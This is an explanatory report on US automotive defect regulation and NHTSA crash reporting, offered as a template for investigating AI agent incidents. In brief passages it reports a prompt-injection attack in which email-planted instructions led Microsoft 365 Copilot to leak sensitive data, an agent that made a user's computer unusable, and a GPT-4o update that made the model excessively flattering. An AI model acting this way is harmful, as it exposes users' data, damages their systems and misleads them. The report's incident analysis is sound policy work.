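# Automotive Defect Investigation as a Template for Investigating AI Agent Incidents

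## How car defects are regulated and what an AI agent is

Automotive defect investigation means finding dangerous faults in vehicles already on the road and having manufacturers repair them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, gathers complaints and crash reports and investigates suspected faults. It can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the fault free of charge. For about ten years, NHTSA has maintained that these powers also cover software that drives vehicles.

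AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. Like cars, they can fail after release in ways their makers did not foresee, but the arrangements for reporting and investigating their failures are new. The system for investigating car defects is decades older and has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021, which makes it a natural candidate for a template.

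### Manufacturers certify their own cars

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, or Safety Act, is the legal basis for regulating car defects. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) chapter states that the Act's purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. Under the Act, NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, minimum requirements for brakes, seat belts, airbags, mirrors and many other features.

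NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies to the dealer that the vehicle meets the applicable standards, and a permanent label on the vehicle shows the certification. The U.S. Code forbids a company from issuing a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Once vehicles are on sale, NHTSA buys some from dealers and tests them, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

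Self-certification can only be as good as the standards behind it, and few standards cover automated driving. In a bulletin on its enforcement powers, NHTSA (2016) acknowledged that it traditionally writes a standard only after a technology is developed and proven, and that this takes time. By July 2025 the agency had finished one rule on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). That rule covered protecting occupants in a crash and did not address the quality of the driving.

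In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA considers whether the software brakes at the right moment a separate question about the driving system's performance. A company could therefore truthfully certify the brakes of a robotaxi that stops well within the required distance but starts braking too late.

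This may change. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved a global technical regulation for automated driving with American support, but it has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA issues its own rule. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill still pending in Congress at midyear, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles. In June NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. For now, the safety of automated driving depends heavily on finding defects after the cars are in use.

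### The power to order a recall

A safety defect is a fault in a vehicle or its equipment that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation the power to act on safety defects, and the Secretary has delegated that power to NHTSA. Before NHTSA makes a decision, the manufacturer can argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. If NHTSA decides that a safety defect exists, the Code requires it to order the manufacturer to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect.

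Manufacturers also have a duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects without being ordered to. According to the Congressional Research Service, some makers of automated vehicles have issued recalls without prompting from the agency, while other recalls were direct responses to an investigation.

NHTSA may seek a recall either because a vehicle violates a safety standard or because it has a safety defect, and it cites a 1998 appeals court decision, *United States v. Chrysler*, to support this. The second ground is more important for automated driving. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA did not need a standard for lane changes to investigate Avride, a company running automated cars in Texas. It opened the investigation after reviewing crash reports and video. According to Covington, the agency said that each crash involved the system's competence at changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering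 the lane ahead, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes at its discretion. It makes recommendations to NHTSA and others, but it cannot regulate or order a recall. In March 2026 it published reports on two fatal crashes, finding that the drivers had relied too heavily on their cars' automation. It recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems. NHTSA had not responded when Covington wrote its review in June.

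### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

NHTSA classifies driving systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. The scale sorts systems by how they divide the work of driving between machine and human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
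| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises throughout | Lane centring plus adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic-jam systems |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, with no human fallback | Rides as a passenger | Robotaxis in certain US cities |
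| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger | None on the market |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the form of driver assistance at the centre of NHTSA's crash reporting, the human is still the driver and must watch the road constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the product is an automated driving system. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order that requires named companies to report certain crashes, defines such a system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The level describes how responsibility is divided, not how well the car drives, so a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even if it steers faultlessly for an hour.

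Systems at Levels 3 and 4 do all the driving, but only within an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is designed to work. The Congressional Research Service cites studies in which partially automated vehicles and their sensors had trouble with snow, work zones, and worn or temporary road markings. The developer of a Level 4 system has to decide whether the domain includes such conditions. If it doesn't, the vehicle has to recognise them and either avoid them or stop. Operating outside the domain can itself be the fault, and the same Congressional Research Service review lists technology that operated beyond its limited operating conditions among the reasons for past recalls of automated vehicles.

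### Why software counts as equipment

The Safety Act applies to motor vehicles and to "motor vehicle equipment", which it defines to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA said that it considers software to be equipment, including programs, instructions, code, data and after-sale updates. Software outside the vehicle could also qualify in some circumstances if it lets a device connect to the vehicle's systems. Some commenters on the draft questioned whether software was equipment, and NHTSA answered that its authority over equipment under the Act is unequivocal.

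The bulletin is nonbinding guidance. But in its crash-reporting order, which binds the companies it names, NHTSA also says that automated driving systems and driver assistance systems, including their software, are motor vehicle equipment.

Under this classification, code that creates an unreasonable risk is defective and calls for a recall, even if the code is not formally labeled as safety-related. The repair can be new code, which manufacturers have sometimes delivered over the air. A manufacturer's failure to provide secure updates may also count as a defect if it leads to a safety risk.

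### An AI agent at work

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. One of its examples is a customer-support agent that looks up a shopper's past orders. A customer of an online shoe shop might tell such an agent that her parcel has not arrived and ask for a refund.

Her message goes first to the scaffold, which is ordinary software wrapped around the AI model. The scaffold adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the agent's role, and passes both to the model. The model is the trained neural network that interprets the request and selects the next step. It cannot open the shop's records itself, so it produces a request to look up the order, which the scaffold carries out through a tool, in this case a connection to the order database. The result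 goes back to the model, which may request another tool, such as one that issues refunds, or write a reply to the customer. The scaffold can keep an activity log of the inputs, any reasoning text the model produced, the tool calls and the outputs.

The exchange involves a developer, which built the model or the agent, a deployer (the shop), which put it to use, and a user (the customer). More companies may be involved, since one can supply the model, another the scaffold and a third the database. A car also contains parts from many suppliers, but its manufacturer certifies the finished vehicle.

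Ezell and colleagues also describe how this agent can fail. The order database limits how many requests it accepts in a given period. When the agent reaches that limit, it cannot retrieve the order history, so it gives generic advice instead of answering about the actual order. The model itself may be working normally. The customer gets a polite, fluent reply and may not realize that anything failed.

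### Incidents and hazards

Whether such a failure counts as an incident depends on what it leads to. The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these kinds:

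- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that has not caused such harm but plausibly could.

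The notes to the definitions make them much broader. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and so does damage to an organisation's reputation. Misuse counts, intentional or not, and so do interactions between two or more agents. If the shoe shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer loses her money, that is an AI incident, but if a clerk spots the mistake before the refusal goes out, it is a hazard. A higher category, the serious AI incident, includes deaths and serious harm to health or property, and Perset and Aranda allow that many small incidents could together amount to a serious one.

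Car regulation uses narrower terms. NHTSA's reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes property damage, injury or death. A safety defect is a property of the product and can exist before any crash. The OECD's term "hazard" covers both near misses and underlying flaws, because it extends to elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context. Applying the car system to AI agents requires separating the two, so that near misses are reported and flaws are fixed.

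### What makes the comparison attractive, and what makes it hard

Level 2 driving systems and AI agents are both software that runs in many places at once. Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A flaw in one version can be present in every car that runs it, and a flaw in an AI model can likewise reach all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to produce the effect. A remote update can introduce a fault like this overnight, and another update can remove it.

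Both also fail in situations too rare or odd for testing to catch reliably. A car may encounter a work zone with temporary markings, and an agent may open a web page that contains hidden instructions to it. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that showing an automated vehicle drives more safely than people do could take a very large number of miles. It adds that frequent updates weaken this evidence, because the new version may perform differently from the one that drove the miles. When testing is this limited, a regulator learns much of what it knows from failures in use, so a system for collecting and investigating those failures is appealing.

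The main difficulty is that a car only drives, while a general-purpose agent does many kinds of work. A driving system with an operational design domain comes with a description of where it should be able to drive. An agent may answer a complaint, write software and book a flight on the same day, using different tools and working for different deployers, and what counts as a failure changes with each task. It is also unclear how to measure exposure, the amount of use against which to count incidents. Agents have no direct equivalent of miles driven, since one task may be a two-line email and the next a week of programming.

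Crashes are also easy to notice, because they leave damage and often a police report and an injured person with a reason to complain. Manufacturers still don't learn of some crashes, especially in privately owned Level 2 cars that send them little data, but someone at the scene knows about the collision. Agents sometimes fail just as visibly. One with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the computer was unusable. Other harms are invisible to the victim. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security testers planted instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive information. The user did not know about the attack and so could not have reported it.

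## What crashes must be reported, by whom and when

When a car with automated driving or driver assistance crashes, the companies behind it, not drivers or victims, have the duty to tell NHTSA. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 names the companies and specifies which crashes they must report and how quickly. The current version, the Third Amended order, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

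NHTSA already had "early warning" rules that required manufacturers to report some deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which it filed in 2026 to renew the programme, explains why those rules were not enough. Manufacturers file early warning reports once a quarter and can leave out a death if nobody has made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports don't show which vehicles had automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. Companies that operate automated cars but don't make them generally don't file reports.

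### The companies on the list

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. NHTSA issued it under a clause in the Safety Act that lets the agency require "any person" to file reports or answer specific questions. This allowed reporting to start quickly. In 2021, companies had to report any crash they learned of ten or more days after NHTSA served them.

The first order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106 names. It includes carmakers such as General Motors and Tesla, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and the bus operator Transdev. Apple and Cruise were on the 2021 list but not the 2025 one. NHTSA expects to add about four companies a year.

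Several of these companies may be involved with the same car, and until 2025 each had to file its own report on a crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information, but every company must still make sure that someone has reported. NHTSA found that the duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.

A list works because few companies build or run these systems. A regulator could name the main developers of AI agents in the same way, but it could not name every business that uses an agent for customer service.

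### Notice, engagement and impact

A company's deadline runs from the day it has "notice" of a crash, which may be long after the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form about an incident that happened or allegedly happened. Vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits all count. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts or disagrees with them, so an email alleging a reportable crash is enough.

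A company must report what it learns, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more information.

The driving system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the start of the crash and its end. This window covers crashes in which the system hands back control, or the driver overrides it, just before impact. Since 2023 it has also covered failed attempts to switch the system on. Such a window would be hard to set for an AI agent, whose faulty code may run for months before it does damage.

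Finally, there must be a physical impact on a public road, but the reporting company's vehicle does not have to hit anything. When a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi counts as involved if it contributed to the collision or someone alleges that it did.

### Five days or a month

A company has five calendar days to report a crash that results in any of the following:

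- a death;
- a person's transport to hospital for treatment;
- a strike on a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- the deployment of an air bag in any vehicle involved;
- the towing of any vehicle involved, but only if the reporting company's vehicle has an automated driving system.

An injury counts whether the person was inside or outside the automated vehicle. The deadline does not change if it falls on a weekend or holiday.

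Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of the crash. The company must report a crash if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. The exemption therefore mainly covers minor crashes in which someone else hits the automated car, such as when a driver does $600 of damage to a stopped robotaxi.

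Companies do not have to file monthly reports for driver assistance systems. A Level 2 car can hit a barrier and be towed away without any report to NHTSA, as long as no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The agency justifies the difference on the grounds that automated driving systems have more control over the vehicle. There is still reason to cover driver assistance, even though the human is legally the driver. The original version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) pointed out that foreseeable misuse, including a driver's overreliance on the system, may be a safety defect.

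NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year under the current rules. About 3,700 would be first reports on driver assistance and about 5,400 would be first reports on automated driving, with slightly more than half of the latter on the five-day track. The rest would be updates.

### Confidential fields and penalties

NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit. A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the name or version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for an outsider trying to learn what went wrong. NHTSA withholds the information while its chief counsel decides whether each claim is justified. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson were still questioning how much the public can learn from redacted filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more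 fatal crashes*).

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, penalties for a single late report would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, but penalties for 100 late reports could reach it in about 50 days. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue to obtain the missing answers. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into whether reports met the order's requirements.

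### One crash from notice to update

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 a privately owned car runs into the back of a stopped van, and an ambulance takes the van's driver to hospital. The car's Level 2 system was on, but the car sends no crash data to its manufacturer. On 17 March an employee of the manufacturer sees a social media post by the van driver's brother, who describes the collision and the hospital stay and blames the driving system. The manufacturer now has notice of the crash, even though it cannot confirm anything in the post.

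The five days end on Sunday 22 March, so the company files on Friday 20 March. An employee chooses the "5-Day" report type in NHTSA's web portal and enters what the company knows about the vehicle, the system, the damage and the injuries. Many answers will be "unknown". The narrative includes a sentence on how the system detects stationary vehicles, which the company considers a trade secret. To protect it, the employee ticks a confidentiality box, puts brackets around the sentence and emails a request with supporting reasons to NHTSA's chief counsel's office. If she forgets the brackets, the confidentiality claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the sentence.

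On 8 April the company learns from a lawyer's letter that the van's driver has died. It must update its report when it receives materially new information for any of nine fields, and the death changes one of them, the highest severity of injury alleged. The other eight are the vehicle identification number, engagement status, source of the information, damage to the vehicle, its movement before the crash, air bag deployment, data availability and the narrative. The company must complete the whole form again, because an update may not refer back to the earlier report. The update is due on the 15th of the following month, 15 May, so the record can show a hospital visit for five weeks after the company learns of the death.

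The 2021 order would have required a first report by 18 March and a second by 27 March. The company would still have had until 15 May to report the death.

### How the rules changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) explains that the August 2021 amendment only moved reporting from PDF forms to a web portal. The changes in 2023 and 2025 altered the reporting duties.

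| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
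| Other crashes, automated driving | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, subject to the $1,000 rule |
| Later updates | Any material news | Any material news | Nine fields, five-day reports only |
| Month with nothing to report | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

Walters and Watkins (2023) write in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the 2023 amendment addressed industry concerns and formalized some practices NHTSA already required. The amendment gave companies more time to report crashes that were reportable only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. It also broadened the order in one respect, by introducing the rule on failed attempts to switch a system on (NHTSA, *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2023).

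The 2025 amendment mostly removed reporting duties. The most obvious cut is the tow-away report for driver assistance, but the change from "involved" to "struck" also matters. Under the earlier versions, a cyclist could be "involved" in a crash without any contact if someone alleged that she had influenced the driving, so a car that swerved around her and scraped a parked vehicle needed a one-day report. Now the same crash goes into the monthly report if the car has an automated driving system and the scrape causes property damage. If the car has only a Level 2 system, the crash needs no report unless another trigger applies.

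### Arguments over speed, notice and secrecy

The industry had wanted a single five-day deadline from the start. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a trade group for carmakers and suppliers, argued that this deadline would ease the reporting burden, keep the information timely and make the ten-day update unnecessary. Other commenters told NHTSA that a one-day deadline made mistakes more likely.

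By 2025 NHTSA acknowledged that the one-day reporting rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. It added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. But that contact is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could choose not to call.

The current version saves companies a modest amount of money. NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes them 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for the average company. The trade group complained in 2021 that the agency's estimates at the time left out some sources of work, so the true figure may be higher.

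In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order, but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about underreporting. It set out its case in more detail when the programme came up for renewal in 2026. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect such information. NHTSA began the renewal process on 4 March with *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

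Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) objects mainly to the definition of notice. A manufacturer can collect data from its cars to improve its product without using that data to find crashes. The comment cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford had not designed its existing data programmes to transmit crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a fatal crash in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor them to have a duty to identify and report crashes.

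The Ford cases suggest that the long argument over a one-day or five-day reporting deadline was about a smaller delay than the time it takes a manufacturer to learn of a crash. They also point to a bad incentive, since a manufacturer that monitors its cars less has to report fewer crashes. A reporting duty that used the same definition of notice for AI developers would reward those that keep no activity logs.

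Consumer Reports also objects to the redaction of crash narratives. It accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA says companies should limit their claims to the specific information the law protects. Under the order, the company puts brackets around the text it claims is confidential, and the public sees the redacted version unless the chief counsel rejects the claim.

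NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, most in favour of a three-year extension. State licensing officials supported it in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*. Commenters also proposed changes to the definitions of notice and crash, among other things. NHTSA left the order unchanged, saying that it had struck the right balance and that most of the proposals went beyond the scope of a renewal. In May 2026 it asked OMB for three more years. A June copy of the agency's list of amendments shows none after 2025.

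### Failures that trigger no report

The order does not require a report when a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus with children about to cross, as long as it hits nothing and causes no other collision. Every version of the order has defined a crash in a way that excludes such incidents. The 2021 text nevertheless said that the search for defects "should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur", a passage that the 2025 text leaves out.

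NHTSA can still act on such failures, because the order allows it to consider and investigate incidents without a crash. But it has to learn of them in some other way, such as from a complaint, a video or a call from the police. Cars passing school buses eventually led to a recall. A blocked ambulance can lead to a death even when there is no collision for a company to report. In July 2026, according to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026), the agency demanded that companies stop driverless cars from entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and gave them until the end of the month to present solutions. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the head of NHTSA as describing a "clear pattern".

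For AI agents this gap would be much wider, since most of their failures involve no physical impact. The public seems to want broader reporting for cars. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

Federal rules on driving behaviour could eventually fill part of the gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. OMB's regulatory agenda lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on tests of automated driving and on metrics to track its safety. The rulemaking would begin with a request for public comment, so binding rules are some way off.

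California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. Its testing rules have long required companies to report, within ten days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. The deadline is longer than NHTSA's five days for serious crashes, but California has no $1,000 threshold. The permit system does not cover driver assistance, so California gets no such reports on Level 2 cars.

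The state has also collected information on failures without a crash. Companies testing automated cars had to report their miles driven and disengagements each year. A disengagement is when the system fails or the test driver takes over for safety. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing these counts with reports on system failures and on vehicles that get stuck in traffic. From July 2026, a separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777, allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice creates an official record of a violation, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus, even if there is no crash.

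## What the crash reports can and cannot show

NHTSA can follow up a crash report as a lead or count it towards a system's crash rate. A lead can be useful even when the report is incomplete and few others resemble it. Calculating a crash rate requires a nearly complete count of crashes and a figure for the miles driven. The agency designed its crash-reporting order to produce leads. In its May notice on renewing the programme, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and said that it was not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

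In October 2024, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system, after receiving reports of four FSD crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the office reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Nine incidents are far too few to estimate how often FSD fails in glare or dust, but they followed a pattern, and the office moved the case to a more detailed stage.

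### From filings to crashes

There are many more filings than crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collected every filing on automated driving systems in a release that runs to August 2026, then removed the duplicates and the incidents that did not belong.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep only crashes with the system verified as engaged | 3,253 |
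| Drop crashes in parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports on the same crash | 2,668 |
| Drop incidents whose narratives rule them out | 2,450 |

As a count of crashes, the first number is 54% too high. The last step removed incidents that were not crashes, happened on private property, or occurred with the system off.

Many of the duplicates arose because two companies reported the same crash. General Motors owned Cruise, and NHTSA's list named both companies, so each Cruise crash produced two sets of reports. Transdev, which supplied Waymo's test drivers, reported the same crashes as Waymo. NHTSA assigns an incident number so that users can match such reports, and Jang found only five pairs not matched by these numbers.

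The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, is less satisfied with the files. In its comment on the renewal, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), IIHS complained that duplicate records often contain different information and asked NHTSA to identify one primary record for each crash. The 2025 limit on duplicate reports should help.

Even a clean list of incidents contains many that a human driver would never report. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced them to 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these, including cases where a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, ran over small debris or came into contact with the arm of a parking gate. They judged that 22% of the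 remaining 736 might have been serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. The original 1,692 records thus contained roughly 160 crashes of the kind that appear in police data.

NHTSA's own staff are similarly cautious about the numbers. Espeland (2026), presenting the agency's analysis of 1,493 crashes of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, said that the statistics were descriptive and that "no safety claims are being made".

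Lambert (2026) counted nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes reported by Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total, in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for the electric-car site Electrek.

### Counts without miles

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA warns that a company may have more crashes than another simply because it operates more vehicles over many more miles.

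Tesla reported 135 driver assistance crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July, a 75% rise in four months (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The system may have become more dangerous, but owners may also have driven more miles with it, or Tesla may have become better at finding crashes. Lambert believes that Tesla's systems cover more miles than any other carmaker's, and so does not treat Tesla's higher total as a problem in itself.

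Dividing incident counts by miles driven can reverse the direction of a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied this correction to autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The raw count rose very slightly over time, while the number of incidents per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. The rate was also flawed, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

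IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location for each company's whole fleet. NHTSA refused, arguing that this would change the focus of the programme and add to the burden on companies. The agency can still demand mileage once it has opened an investigation. That may be enough for its own purposes, but it leaves the public unable to compare most companies.

### The effect of unequal detection

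Companies also detect different shares of their crashes, and mileage data would not correct for this. Suppose two companies' fleets each have 100 crashes in 100 million miles. The first company receives detailed data from its cars and detects 90% of the crashes. The second relies largely on complaints and news stories and detects 30%. If both report every crash they know about, the first reports 90 and the second reports 30, even though their crash rates are the same.

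| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 100 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
| Reported crashes | 90 | 30 |
| Reported rate per million miles | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Actual rate per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first fleet looks three times as dangerous only because its company detects a larger share of its crashes. The reported rate is the actual rate multiplied by the share detected. If the second fleet had 200 crashes instead of 100, its company would report 60, and its rate of 0.6 would still look better than the first fleet's 0.9. The two would look equal only if the second fleet crashed three times as often as the first. Unequal activity logs would distort a comparison of two AI developers in the same way.

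A researcher who knew what share of crashes each company detected could correct the rates, but the reports omit the crashes that a company missed. Comparing only severe crashes helps somewhat, because deaths and air bag deployments are harder to miss than dents. It does not remove the problem for driver assistance. As the previous section described, Ford learned of two fatal crashes only weeks later. NHTSA adds that a crash can go unreported when the owner contacts the manufacturer without mentioning that the system was on and the car's data cannot show whether it was.

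A single company's ability to detect crashes can also change over time. During the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly. The defects office believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A rise in Tesla's reported crashes could therefore partly reflect fixes to its data systems.

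Robotaxi operators get better information about crashes than carmakers do, because they run their own fleets and their cars carry many sensors and usually send back detailed data. NHTSA says these operators can generally report crashes promptly and in detail. Differences in crash detection are therefore a much greater obstacle to comparing carmakers' driver assistance systems than to studying one robotaxi company.

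### Unknown injuries and misleading tows

A company may know from a car's data that an air bag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt, so its first report lists the injury as unknown. In its 2026 estimates, NHTSA expected companies to update only 9% of driver assistance reports and 4% of five-day reports on automated driving. Some of the other reports will have been complete from the start, but companies do not have to look for missing facts, so an "unknown" can remain indefinitely.

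The narrative does not reliably fill the gaps. Jang used a language model to judge from the narratives which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police, then checked its answers against the form's other fields. The narratives omitted the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, and the air bag deployment in at least 20 of 112. They omitted police involvement in 237 of 512 crashes. A reader who relied on the narrative alone would underestimate how serious some of these crashes were.

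Tows, by contrast, can make a minor crash look serious. The order treats a tow as a sign of a serious crash for automated vehicles. But in 791 of the incidents Jang studied, only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, because automated vehicles are usually the ones hit, often while stationary. Jang attributes it to operators towing any car that can no longer drive itself, even when the damage is light and may be only a broken sensor.

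The results depend on which tows count as a sign of a severe crash. When Jang counted any tow, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained in the severe group.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was carrying someone, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Empty cars do reduce the number of people hurt, but that part of the difference is not evidence of how well the software drives.

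### Tesla's redacted narratives

Outsiders cannot check the narrative in most driver assistance reports because Tesla redacts almost all of its own. Lambert found that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports every year. It also withheld the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives, which makes it hard to believe that describing a crash must reveal trade secrets, even if a particular sentence sometimes might.

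Lambert has still identified some of the crashes. Tesla's reports show the city, month, road type, vehicle model, speed before the crash and time of the incident. He converts the time from UTC to local time and looks for a police statement or local news story about a crash in that city at that time, with the same model and outcome.

One match concerns a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland. Police said that at about 12:45 a.m. on 12 July 2026 a Tesla Model 3 turned left and failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle. The motorcyclist, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert linked the crash to a report in which Tesla recorded a left turn at 20 miles per hour and marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The crash was one of four, with seven deaths in all, that he matched to reports for July. None of the public accounts had mentioned the driver assistance system. In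 November Hill and Parkinson reported that the investigation had identified three more.

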